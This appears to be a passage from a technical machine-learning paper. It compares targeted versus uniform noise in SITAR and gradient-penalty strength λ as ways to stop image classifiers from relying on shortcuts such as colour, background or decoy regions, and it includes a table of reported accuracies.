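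### Targeted and uniform noise in SITAR

SITAR gives a more direct comparison, using two kinds of noise in the same network. In the targeted version, Pal and colleagues scale the noise on each latent coordinate by that coordinate's correlation with the label. In ColorMNIST, changing the coordinate most correlated with the label altered the digit's colour but mostly preserved its shape.

The uniform version sets every correlation to 1, so for the same overall setting it adds at least as much noise to every coordinate as the targeted version does, including the one for colour. Yet only the targeted noise improved accuracy on reversed colours. Uniform noise also obscures the coordinates for shape, so colour can remain the more reliable clue.

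The targeted version has its own weakness because it adds independent noise to each coordinate. Pal and colleagues varied how strongly training pushed the coordinates to represent separate properties. When the push was weak, the correlation with the label spread over many coordinates, and accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%. Proposition 1 would predict this for a signal with many noisy copies. The drop may also have happened because colour and shape shared coordinates, so that noise on one damaged the other.

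The same difficulty may explain SITAR's weaker results on natural photographs. In tests where the shortcut predicted every training label, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% when the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, accuracy rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%. Pal and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the background being spread over the image and hard to isolate in a few coordinates.

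### Raising λ to compensate

In the linear model, increasing the gradient penalty's λ is enough to make up for a region having more pixels. With a thousand pixels and K = 10, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowers the region's total weight from 0.99 to 0.09, and the core's weight rises to make up the difference. The larger λ has no downside here because the penalty does not apply to the core's weight.

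Matching this with independent noise would require σ ≈ 32, far beyond the range of real pixel values. The penalty also computes the average exactly, while random draws would estimate it poorly. With one draw per training step, the variance of the noise term's estimated gradient is D + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, so it would take about a thousand draws per step to make the random error as small as the gradient itself.

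However, raising λ leaves the model's response to the digit intact only if the region stays in one place. In the half-image Decoy-MNIST, the decoy and the digit swap sides at random, so every pixel belongs to the region in half of the images. For a linear model, the penalty then averages to (λ/2)‖w‖² over all the weights w. This is ordinary weight decay, which weakens the model's response to the digit as much as its response to the decoy. A nonlinear network can learn to recognize which side holds the decoy, but it still uses many of the same weights for both sides.

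Heo and colleagues tried six values of λ on this data set. The table compares their results with the region's total weight in the linear model for K = 10 and a fixed region of 1,176 values.

| λ | Region's weight, linear model | Average accuracy, network | Worst-group accuracy, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 49.1% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 50.1% | 35.2% |
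| 500 | 0.19 | 48.0% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 49.6% | 30.5% |

Between λ = 20 and λ = 1,000, the linear model loses most of its dependence on the region, but the network's accuracy hardly changes. Over-smoothing and flatness at the training images both remain possible explanations.

Heat maps from the Plant data offer some support for over-smoothing, which Heo and colleagues also suspect. On three sample images, the network trained with the penalty relied on a small part of the leaf, while networks trained with IBP-Ex used a wider area. A directional penalty can also be too strong. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on images with the shortcut rose with λ up to a point and then fell. They expect this when h is slightly wrong or overlaps with useful features.

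Heo and colleagues did not need a large λ when they combined the penalty with PGD-Ex at κ = 3. Worst-group accuracy was 57.2% with λ = 0.0001, 94.2% with λ = 0.1 and 95.8% with λ = 1, but it fell to 87.6% with λ = 5. In the linear model, by contrast, a penalty of λ = 0.1 would leave more than 99.9% of the weight on the decoy.
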